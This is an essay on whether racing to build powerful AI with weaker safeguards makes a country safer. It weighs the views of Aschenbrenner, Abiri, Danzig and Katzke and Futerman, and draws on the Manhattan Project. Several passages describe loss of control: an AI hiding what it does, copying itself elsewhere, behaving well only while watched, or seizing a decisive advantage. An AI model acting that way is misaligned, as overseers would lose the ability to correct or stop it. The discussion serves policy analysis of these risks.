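# Does developing powerful AI without safety measures make a country safer across short and long time horizons?

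## What it means for a country to be safer, and what counts as a safety measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of national security policy, as rockets and computers did earlier. The most important systems here are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models on huge amounts of data using warehouses full of specialised chips. Training produces a long list of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Frontier models write software, carry out research tasks and find security flaws in other people's programs. Governments expect them to matter for intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning.

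Many officials and company leaders describe AI development as a race, because so much seems to depend on who has the best models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects American examples. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. In 2024 a US government commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

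Talk of a race leads easily to the speed-first view, which holds that a country gains more security from reaching powerful AI sooner than it loses by weakening safeguards. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who rejects this view, calls its purest form the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). This is the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Whether this belief is true depends partly on what "safer" means, and people who disagree about AI policy often mean different things by it.

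### Relative and absolute security

Relative security is a country's strength compared with a rival's. An old argument for caring about it comes from the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, whom Abiri cites. Organski argued that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Absolute security is a low chance of grave harm from any source, whether a rival state, a criminal gang or the country's own AI systems.

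Suppose a country rushes to deploy a model that finds software flaws faster than anything its rival has, and does little to protect the weights. Its intelligence services can now break into the rival's networks more easily, so it is more secure relative to the rival. A few months later, a criminal group steals the weights and uses the model to attack the country's hospitals and banks. The country is still ahead of its rival, but it is more likely to suffer serious damage than it was before the model existed.

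Suppose, using invented figures, that rushing to build powerful AI cuts the yearly chance of a disastrous attack by a rival from 3% to 1%, but raises the yearly chance of disaster from everything else from 1% to 5%. The total rises from about 4% to about 6%, so rushing makes the country less safe. If the other dangers had risen only to 2%, the total would have fallen to about 3%, and rushing would have made the country safer.

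So the speed-first view need not rest on a muddle between the two ideas. A careful defender can grant that absolute security is what counts and argue that a stronger rival is the largest threat to it. That seems the right way to set up the question. Strength against a rival then counts for as much harm as it prevents, and it has to compete with whatever harm the hurry adds. (Governments may also want strength for the sake of influence or prestige, but those are different goods from safety.)

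### The kinds of safety measure

A safety measure is any step that lowers the risk from an AI system. The most familiar kind is testing, including red teaming, in which companies have experts attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, told a Senate subcommittee about one such exercise in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity specialists to learn whether AI could fill in the harder steps of using biology to cause harm. The models of that year could fill in some of these steps, but not reliably.

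Alignment work tries to give a model the aims its developers intend. Anthropic's example was constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. When alignment work fails, the result is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Monitoring and shutdown matter once a model is in use. Amodei mentioned software that detects and disrupts users who are trying to break Anthropic's rules. For an AI agent, a model that carries out long chains of actions by itself, the equivalent measures are a log that people or other programs check while the agent works and a reliable way to stop it.

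Protecting a model from theft starts with securing its weights, and Amodei asked Congress to require frontier developers to store them under strict cybersecurity standards. A rival can also copy a model's abilities cheaply without access to its weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories in late 2026.

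Limits on misuse determine who may use a model and for what. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI, the US company behind the GPT models, offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to security customers it has approved. The restriction makes sense because the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing.

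### "Without safety measures" is a matter of degree

Hardly anyone proposes dropping all of these measures. A model with no alignment work behind it would follow instructions badly, and few customers would want it. Developers adjust how strict the safeguards are, and sometimes they sell the same model with two levels of safeguards. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's two releases of 9 November 2026 as versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified and some business customers.

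The measures also differ in how much they slow a country down. Long rounds of testing delay release. Guarding the weights is expensive and inconvenient, but a country that wants to stay ahead has reason to do it anyway, because a rival who stole the weights would erase its lead. Amodei presented security for stored models as part of keeping America's lead. A supporter of the speed-first view could accept guarding the weights and still object to mandatory testing.

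Developers' practices can also differ from what the law requires. Abiri writes about deregulation, such as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025, which never became law. Repealing a rule does not by itself end the practice it required, because a company may keep testing to protect its customers or its reputation. Likewise, passing a rule may change little. Regulation matters to a country's safety as one influence on what developers do.

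The dispute, then, is over how much safeguard to trade for how much speed. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that rigorous testing standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. He later wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China (the time China would need to match a capability they already have), or Chinese projects will pass them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian worries that without one, getting further ahead becomes a permanent reason to postpone any restraint. This is a fair objection to a vague target, but it does not show that the right lead is small.

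### Four routes to harm

Weaker safeguards can hurt the country that weakens them in four main ways.

One risk is an accident, in which the system fails or takes a wrong action with high confidence while its operators can still switch it off. For example, an AI agent helping to run an electricity grid might misread a sensor and cut power to a city. Amodei warned in 2023 that highly autonomous systems could "simply make catastrophic mistakes".

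Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. After an accident, engineers can halt the faulty system and repair it, but a misaligned system with enough skill might hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues regard this as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. They argue that a state might seem to have won a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, when the AI actually held that advantage.

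The technology can also spread. Amodei named three ways malicious groups might get powerful AI: building it from scratch, stealing it from a company's servers, or adapting a model whose developer has published the weights. Distillation is a fourth. In these cases, the harm comes from who uses the model, which may work exactly as designed.

The last item on the list is rivals' reactions, which can make a country less safe even if its AI works as intended and nobody steals it. In a security dilemma, steps that one country takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. AI may be especially prone to this. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles, so each side has to guess at the other's strength. If a government fears that a rival's AI will soon be able to find its missile submarines, it may become quicker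 to fire in a crisis, even if that fear is mistaken.

No single safeguard covers all four. Strong protection against theft does nothing about misalignment, and a shutdown switch doesn't help once an outsider is running a copy. A country could therefore cut one kind of measure at little risk and another at great risk, which is a reason to distrust totals such as "more safety" or "less safety". These risks must be weighed against the danger that the speed-first view stresses, which is that a rival develops powerful AI first and uses its strength. Rendall and colleagues also count being overtaken among the dangers of a race, since at most one country can win it.

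### Three horizons

The effect on a country's safety may be different after six months than after five years, so the question has to include a time horizon. In testimony on 25 July 2023, Amodei sorted the risks of AI into short-term risks that were already present or about to be, medium-term risks that he expected in two to three years, and long-term risks that he did not date. Abiri borrowed these three periods, defined them more precisely, and tested the speed-first view by asking whether deregulation helps or hinders in each.

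| Horizon | Abiri's limits | What Amodei put there in 2023 | Dates, counted from the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near term | About the next year | Bias, privacy, factual errors, misinformation | To July 2024 |
| Medium term | One to three years | Large-scale misuse, above all in biology; shifts in the balance of power | July 2024 to July 2026 |
| Long term | More than three years | Autonomous systems that people struggle to control | From July 2026 |

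By that count the long term has already begun. The date depends on Abiri's cut-off, since Amodei named none, and the exact month matters little. But the description fits better now than it did in 2023, when Amodei said that most AI systems were passive and only talked with users. By October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, was grading them on whole scientific workflows that they carry out by themselves on a computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 63%.

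The time horizons start from the date of each new decision. If a government relaxes its safeguards in December 2026, the near term runs to about the end of 2027, the medium term to the end of 2029, and the long term begins after that.

### The frontier in December 2026

American companies lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the ranking the trade press quotes most, which combines tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). All three models appeared within nine days of one another in November. The top score on 27 October was 58.

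China is second. In the October ranking, its best entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 46 points, 12 behind the leader. The best models whose weights were already public, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, are also Chinese and scored 32 each. The time these gaps represent is harder to estimate. Ahmed writes that Chinese models fall up to nine months behind, but according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found them almost level on a different benchmark.

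AI capability is growing fast by almost any measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. METR (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. Prices are also falling. GPT-6.2 Sol, an OpenAI model from November 2026, matches GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task.

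Part of the pace now comes from AI itself. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's rough estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. If the estimate is roughly right, a three-year horizon starting in 2026 includes much more technical change than the one that started with Amodei's testimony.

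The steepest curves may overstate AI progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, with the gap widening over 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and slower where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing evaluations is safety work, so for now AI tools speed up building models more than testing them.

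## The case that speed makes a country safer

The speed-first view has shaped American policy since early 2025, and it had official backers before that. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at a summit in Paris three months later. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025).

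Secretary of War Pete Hegseth put the trade-off more bluntly in a January 2026 memo on military AI from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. He wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". President Trump repeated his slogan in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, this time as "whoever wins SI wins", according to RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026). SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's new name for AI in general, though most writers use the word only for AI far more capable than the best human experts.

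The reasoning behind these slogans is better than the slogans themselves, and much of it appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

### The danger from a stronger rival

A country can be careful with its own AI and still be harmed by someone else's. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, completing decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

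Nuclear weapons might not protect a country that fell behind. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find missile submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and mass-produced interceptors could stop the remaining missiles. The country would then lose its last means of refusing a rival's demands. He also worries that robot police and soldiers that obeyed a single dictator would end the risk of coups and revolts at home, so the regime might never fall.

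The Gulf War shows the effect of a decades-long gap in military technology, but it doesn't show that a year or two of better AI would open such a gap, because a country would still have to test new weapons and build them in large numbers. Aschenbrenner accepts that this could slow things down, but he expects robots to take over the factory work too. That has not happened yet, so this part of the case is about the long term.

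In the near term, a rival could do serious damage with the best hacking tools alone, without superintelligence. Vance said in September 2026 that hacking was the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*.

Supporters also expect superior strength to prevent wars. Organski argued that a large imbalance of power makes war less likely, and he thought the risk was greatest when a dissatisfied challenger had nearly caught up. On that theory, a narrow American lead over China is more dangerous than a wide one. A team of Harvard students made a similar case in a debate that the Belfer Center summarised in *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* in March 2026. They argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that moving first is the best deterrent.

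But Organski was thinking of population, industry and political organisation, which change slowly and which rivals can see. AI capability changes within months and is hard to observe, so a rival may not know how weak it has become. Aschenbrenner himself expects that, before the leader pulls away for good, there will be a dangerous period in which the countries behind have a strong reason to disable its data centres. Trying to gain superiority could therefore provoke an attack, even though having it may well deter one.

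### Why a few months might matter

A lead of a few months is worth little in most technologies, but it could matter more in AI because AI speeds up AI research. Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B, and the next generation of models doubles the speed of research. In the six months before B gets these models, A makes twelve months' worth of progress at the old pace while B makes six, so the gap between their best systems doubles.

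A's lead is still six months, because B now has the faster models too and can make in six months the progress that used to take twelve. But the gap in capability at any given moment has grown, and that gap is what would count in a war. Aschenbrenner makes the same point when he writes that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. The lead in time would grow only if B gained less from the speed-up than A did, perhaps because B had fewer chips.

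There is some evidence for the first half of this argument. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which matches the doubling in the example, although the estimate covers only well-defined tasks. There is less evidence that the lead is growing. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In September he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI claimed their lead was widening because AI was improving itself, and added that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories.

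A lead could also give a country time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expects the greatest technical dangers when AI is improving itself fastest. At that point he wants the leading country to be able to use part of its lead to stop for perhaps six months, or to move much of its computing power from building models to alignment. He thinks fear of China would rule this out if the lead were only two months, but that a two-year lead would leave enough time. The longer lead would also let the United States offer China a deal once China could see that it was going to lose.

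If a country gains three months by skipping safety testing and later pauses for three months to do it, it has only delayed the testing. This helps only if the work is more useful later. It might be, since researchers could study the dangerous system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and they would have better AI tools. But those tools currently help more with building models than with evaluating them, and some protections cannot wait, such as securing a model's weights before a thief copies them. Qian's worry applies here too, since a government with a lead may keep finding reasons not to pause for safety work.

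### Learning from use, and doubting the rival

Hegseth's memo relies heavily on learning by doing. He wants the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, feedback from users within days, and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This is sensible up to a point, because testers can only try the situations they think of, while the department's three million personnel will run into many more. A fault found in a peacetime office also does less harm than one found in combat. Vance has applied similar thinking to regulation. He would rely on competition and product liability first, and add rules if those fail.

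Learning from use works well for faults that are common, easy to notice and not very harmful. If an AI tool keeps misreading supply forms, enough people will complain that someone fixes it. A fault that appears once in ten million uses, or only in a crisis, can stay hidden until it does great harm. A misaligned model that behaved well while people were watching would also pass this sort of trial by use. Learning from failures also requires someone to count them. In the public part of the memo, Hegseth orders metrics for speed, usage, effect on missions and the models' "objectivity", but none for errors or accidents.

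Every country could be more cautious if rivals slowed down together, but supporters of the speed-first view doubt that they will. "China has no guardrails," Trump told CBS in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. If a rival will develop AI as fast as it can whatever others do, a country that slows down alone falls behind and gains nothing.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", partly because he distrusts China and partly because a country that cheated for a few months might gain a decisive advantage in AI. Arms control could work in the 1980s, he argues, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have been left defenceless if the other had secretly built more. With AI, even governments that wanted a treaty would have to fear that the other side was cheating.

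Events in autumn 2026 only partly support this pessimism. China does regulate AI. Since 2023 its government has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although much of its concern is political content. In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the leaders did not put this in any written statement.

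Trump also said, after meeting Xi in September, that he did not want to work with him on regulating AI, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Babel's *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ*, which cites Reuters, adds that Xi probably favoured a more active approach to regulation. Washington has been refusing to cooperate too, so it is hard to assume that China would refuse whatever the United States did.

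### How much safety the supporters would give up

Hegseth goes furthest, listing testing and certification in the memo among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". He also sets up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he wants models free of company rules that limit lawful military uses. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him saying of such obstacles in a speech that month, "we are blowing up these barriers".

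Still, the memo is mostly about how the military adopts models that companies have already trained. Hegseth also never defines "alignment", so his sentence about it could refer to models that pursue their own aims or merely to models that follow instructions imperfectly.

Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, objects in particular to one safeguard, government approval before release. In August 2026 he compared this to queuing at the DMV, the office that issues American driving licences. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

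Yet when Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for slower development in September, Sacks told them to slow down without waiting for the government. In his post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he gave commercial reasons for caution. He wrote that a company could face enormous legal claims if its model enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers dislike models that behave unpredictably.

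This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's warnings about China. If the American lead is so fragile that waiting for approval would lose it, a voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies would endanger it too. Sacks could reply that companies can quickly end a voluntary slowdown if China gets close, while a law is harder to undo quickly. But that would mean he objects more to government control than to slowing down.

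Vance's position is also milder than his best-known line suggests. In the same Paris speech, he said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). By September 2026, he was saying that careful regulation could make people safer without holding back innovation.

Trump softened his position over the same autumn. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and suggested that winning the race would itself help with the risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). In November he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. In the Phoenix speech he conceded that superintelligence "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it. His one condition throughout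 has been that America stays ahead, but he has not said which safeguards would meet it.

Aschenbrenner's goal is quite different from Hegseth's. He wants the United States to hurry now so that it can slow down later. He most fears a close race in which both sides abandon caution. He would also immediately tighten AI companies' security against spies. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and, with less caution, reach superintelligence first. A government could easily follow his advice to hurry and then fail to slow down.

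### The race against a German bomb

The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program" is named after the best historical case for racing. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin. Germany had excellent physicists, and it soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. Many of the scientists who later built the American bomb had fled from Hitler, and they had no doubt that he would use an atomic bomb if he had one.

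The American effort began slowly but sped up greatly after the US Army took charge in the summer of 1942. Nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for several at once. He also started building factories before scientists had finished the research behind them. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, about three years after the Army took over.

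By then Germany had been out of the war for ten weeks, and it had never come close to building a bomb. Its army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had given up control of the research. The United States had been years ahead, but it didn't know this until November 1944, when American investigators found a physicist's papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done.

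The lead did affect the war with Japan. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still disagree about how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan. The United States was also the world's only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

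Supporters can fairly say that racing to build the atomic bomb was the right decision even though Germany turned out to be far behind. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and it would have been a catastrophe if only Hitler had nuclear weapons. It was worth spending $2 billion to avoid even a modest chance of that. The same reasoning applies to a secret Chinese AI programme that might be further along than it looks.

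The project is weaker evidence for cutting safeguards. Its speed came mostly from money, priority for scarce materials and work on several methods at once. At Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, caution saved time. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, insisted on room for about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary. When the first reactor kept shutting down in September 1944 because a by-product was absorbing neutrons, extra fuel in those channels got it working again.

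The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort, the original reason for the race. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. They had other reasons to continue, since the United States was still at war with Japan. But this was the kind of moment when Aschenbrenner would want the leader to use some of its lead to be more cautious, and the project continued as fast as it could.

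### What has to be true for the view to hold

Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the speed-first view: the lead lasts, safeguards slow development, and the country is safer overall for having hurried. The arguments above also depend on what the rival would do and on whether the leader keeps control of its own AI. Put together, the view holds if:

- a hostile rival would otherwise get powerful AI first, or get close enough to do grave harm with it;
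- the safeguards in question take enough time to change that;
- the lead lasts long enough for the country to use it;
- nobody steals the weights, and the AI does what its operators intend;
- the harm that speed prevents is greater than the harm it adds.

If a country's lead is long enough to be worth much, safeguards are unlikely to erase it. If the United States leads by six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, two months of extra testing would still leave it four to seven months ahead. If testing each model also delayed work on the next, however, the delays would use up most or all of that lead after three or four generations. With a lead of only two months, the same testing could let a rival take first place, but the country would have had little time to benefit from being first anyway.

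Rapid self-improvement would resolve this tension, because systems built just two months apart could then differ greatly. The speed-first view is therefore most convincing if AI is about to make AI research many times faster. But Aschenbrenner expects that this is also when it will be hardest to ensure that people can trust and control the AI they build.

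## The case that speed without safeguards makes a country less safe

Critics of the speed-first view argue that a country that rushes to develop AI creates more danger than it removes, though they rarely deny that a stronger rival would be dangerous. They disagree about where AI is heading. Some expect any lead to vanish within months, while others accept, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. Because their arguments rest on different assumptions, they can't simply be combined and have to be assessed separately.

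### Why superiority may not bring security

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He accepts that the American military has good reasons to want better technology than any opponent, including deterrence, since an enemy who expects to lose will probably not attack. But deterrence only influences people who are deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a software error.

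Danzig expects plenty of errors from technologies that are new, complicated, hard to see into and connected to one another. He also expects sabotage, and "emergent effects", meaning trouble that arises when systems interact in ways nobody planned. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he predicts that the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. (He uses "lose control" broadly, so that it covers ordinary accidents as well as AI that resists correction.)

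In his view, being ahead makes this worse because other countries copy the leader's inventions, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. A computer virus or pathogen that escapes from a careless foreign programme can harm Americans too.

Danzig also has little faith in keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what a machine does. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, based partly on an interview with him, explains that this person usually sees only what computers have selected, and so can't check them independently. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as an enemy. The operator didn't override it in time, and both airmen died. On this reasoning, the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans will take part in military decisions made with AI offers less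 protection than it seems to.

Danzig shows that superiority leaves some dangers in place, but he doesn't show that they outweigh the wars it might prevent. He could hardly do so, since he thinks nobody can reliably estimate those dangers. A supporter of the speed-first view could also accept most of his recommendations, which are that the military plan for accidents as well as attacks, design systems that recover from failure, and work with opponents on common safety rules.

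Danzig's argument conflicts with Hegseth's memo mainly over timing. Hegseth wants to deploy models quickly and improve them in use. Danzig warns that once a military depends on a technology, adding controls is extremely expensive and perhaps impossible, citing insecure computer networks as an example.

Even if rivals would invent the same things anyway, American haste brings the danger forward and gives defenders less time to prepare. How much harm this does varies greatly from one technology to another. According to Breaking Defense, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had a useful checklist for judging this, which included whether the country would regret having developed a technology if somebody leaked, stole or copied it. The country probably wouldn't regret a tool that repairs software flaws, but it would regret a model that could help amateurs make a pathogen.

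### Abiri's three premises

Abiri rejects all three assumptions behind the speed-first view: that a lead will last, that safeguards slow development, and that moving faster makes a country safer overall. The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed within months, and well-designed rules in other industries have often helped innovation. Abiri also finds that deregulation makes a country less safe in the near, medium and long term.

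The speed-first view assumes that safeguards slow development, because there is no security reason to drop a safeguard that doesn't. Abiri doubts this assumption, but other critics of racing don't share that doubt. Rendall and colleagues say that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely.

However, even a short lead could make a country safer if the country used it to do something lasting, such as fixing flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker found them. Abiri concedes that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits.

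Fast copying also weakens Abiri's own remedy. If foreign laboratories can match American models within months, criminals can soon get similar tools from abroad, however strictly the United States regulates its own companies. Such rules would protect the country for only about as long as the American lead lasts.

Some safeguards avoid this problem. Companies that make synthetic DNA can stop an attacker by checking orders for dangerous sequences, whichever country's model gave the instructions. Abiri also wants international rules, for the same reason. Still, rapid spread is a better argument for such defences than for rules on one country's developers.

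### Disinformation and national security

Abiri's near-term argument focuses on disinformation, though Abiri says much of it also applies to cybersecurity. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices. The US Justice Department has described a Russian operation that used AI to run fake social media accounts. Abiri recommends tamper-evident labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show people, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. These measures all depend on regulation, so Abiri concludes that deregulation helps adversaries.

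This doesn't establish a net loss of security. The market scare was brief, and Abiri doesn't measure what the Russian accounts achieved. A foreign intelligence service will not label its own forgeries, and it can make them with models whose weights are already public. More importantly, many of these rules apply to social media platforms. Repealing them would barely help anyone train a frontier model faster, so a supporter of the speed-first view could keep them. Abiri also leaves out possible near-term gains, such as better intelligence or stronger hacking tools.

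Cyberattacks would have made a better test. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to both governments and criminals, and releasing it widely without restrictions could cause measurable damage. Limiting access also has a real downside, because the company gives up customers and feedback.

The argument is stronger for the medium term. Abiri's main worry for that period is that people with little training will use models to guide them through making a biological weapon. A single success could kill a great many people, so even a small increase in the odds matters.

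For the long term, Abiri answers three arguments for hurrying to AGI. One is that democracies must get there first so that AGI reflects their values. Abiri replies that rivals can steal a model and alter it, and points to the online leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023. The risk of theft is a reason to guard the weights, but it doesn't show that being first is useless if they stay secure.

Others say that safety researchers need to study the newest models. Abiri answers that researchers who already have full access still struggle to correct deceptive behaviour, and that staged testing lets research continue. That seems right, since a rule against releasing a model doesn't have to stop its developer from studying it.

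The last argument is that a lead in AI abilities compounds while safety discoveries spread freely, so careful countries fall behind and careless ones benefit from their safety research. Abiri's reply to this is the weakest of the three, because it relies on the history of chemical, nuclear and biological controls, and none of those technologies could speed up its own development.

### The Manhattan Trap

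In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's idea that superintelligence would be decisive and ask what else would follow if he were right.

They say a race to superintelligence makes sense only under two assumptions. The first is that whoever builds it first gains a decisive military advantage. That would require its abilities to arrive in a sudden jump, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also require superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence, which Aschenbrenner thinks it might.

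The second assumption is that governments understand all this and care most about their own survival. A government that didn't understand it would have no reason to race.

Now consider the view from Beijing. Chinese leaders would know that an American success could leave them permanently helpless, so they would have every reason to steal the technology, or to sabotage or attack the data centres, before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this:

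- China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against.
- The United States might hide the project, but its data centres, electricity use and researchers' movements would probably give it away.
- China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but that would mean a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

Tighter security doesn't solve the problem either. It can stop spies from stealing the weights and erasing the lead, but that gives China more reason to attack.

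If the United States still builds an AI system that can defeat any army and then loses control of it, its own army won't be able to stop the system. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires very fast improvement, which leaves little time to develop new methods of control. A race also draws people and computing power away from that work.

Even if people can control powerful AI, it matters who does. A company, an agency or a president with a decisive advantage over China would also have one over Congress, the courts and the rest of the American military. They could use it to end the democracy that the AI was meant to defend.

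*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) presents a shorter version of the argument and treats these three dangers as successive barriers. To take an invented figure, if a country had an 80% chance of getting past each barrier, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51%.

The argument about war depends on how seriously rivals take superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that policymakers would easily risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless, partly because they may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But this does little to support racing, because if Chinese leaders dismiss the idea, they aren't racing towards it, and the United States loses its main reason to hurry.

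Katzke and Futerman conclude that the probability of losing control is "high", but their reasoning doesn't support this. They earlier take no position on how likely it is, and their premises show only that it would be more likely than with slower progress. Their claim about how severe a loss of control would be is much better supported, because it follows directly from the assumption that the system could defeat any military.

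The worry about democracy applies to a slow programme too, since an American government that took its time developing superintelligence would have just as much power over its citizens. Haste and secrecy make the problem worse by leaving less time to design checks on that power, but most of the problem comes from the government having superintelligence at all.

The trap argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who only wants better cyber tools than China, but that person can no longer say that national survival justifies dropping safeguards.

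Abiri's argument is strongest if leads are short and of little use, while Katzke and Futerman's holds only if a lead is decisive. The speed-first view is probably easiest to defend between these cases, where a country leads by perhaps a year in AI that is valuable but not decisive and fairly easy to control. Danzig's points about ordinary accidents and copied technology are the more relevant objections in that case.

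### Whether governments would choose restraint

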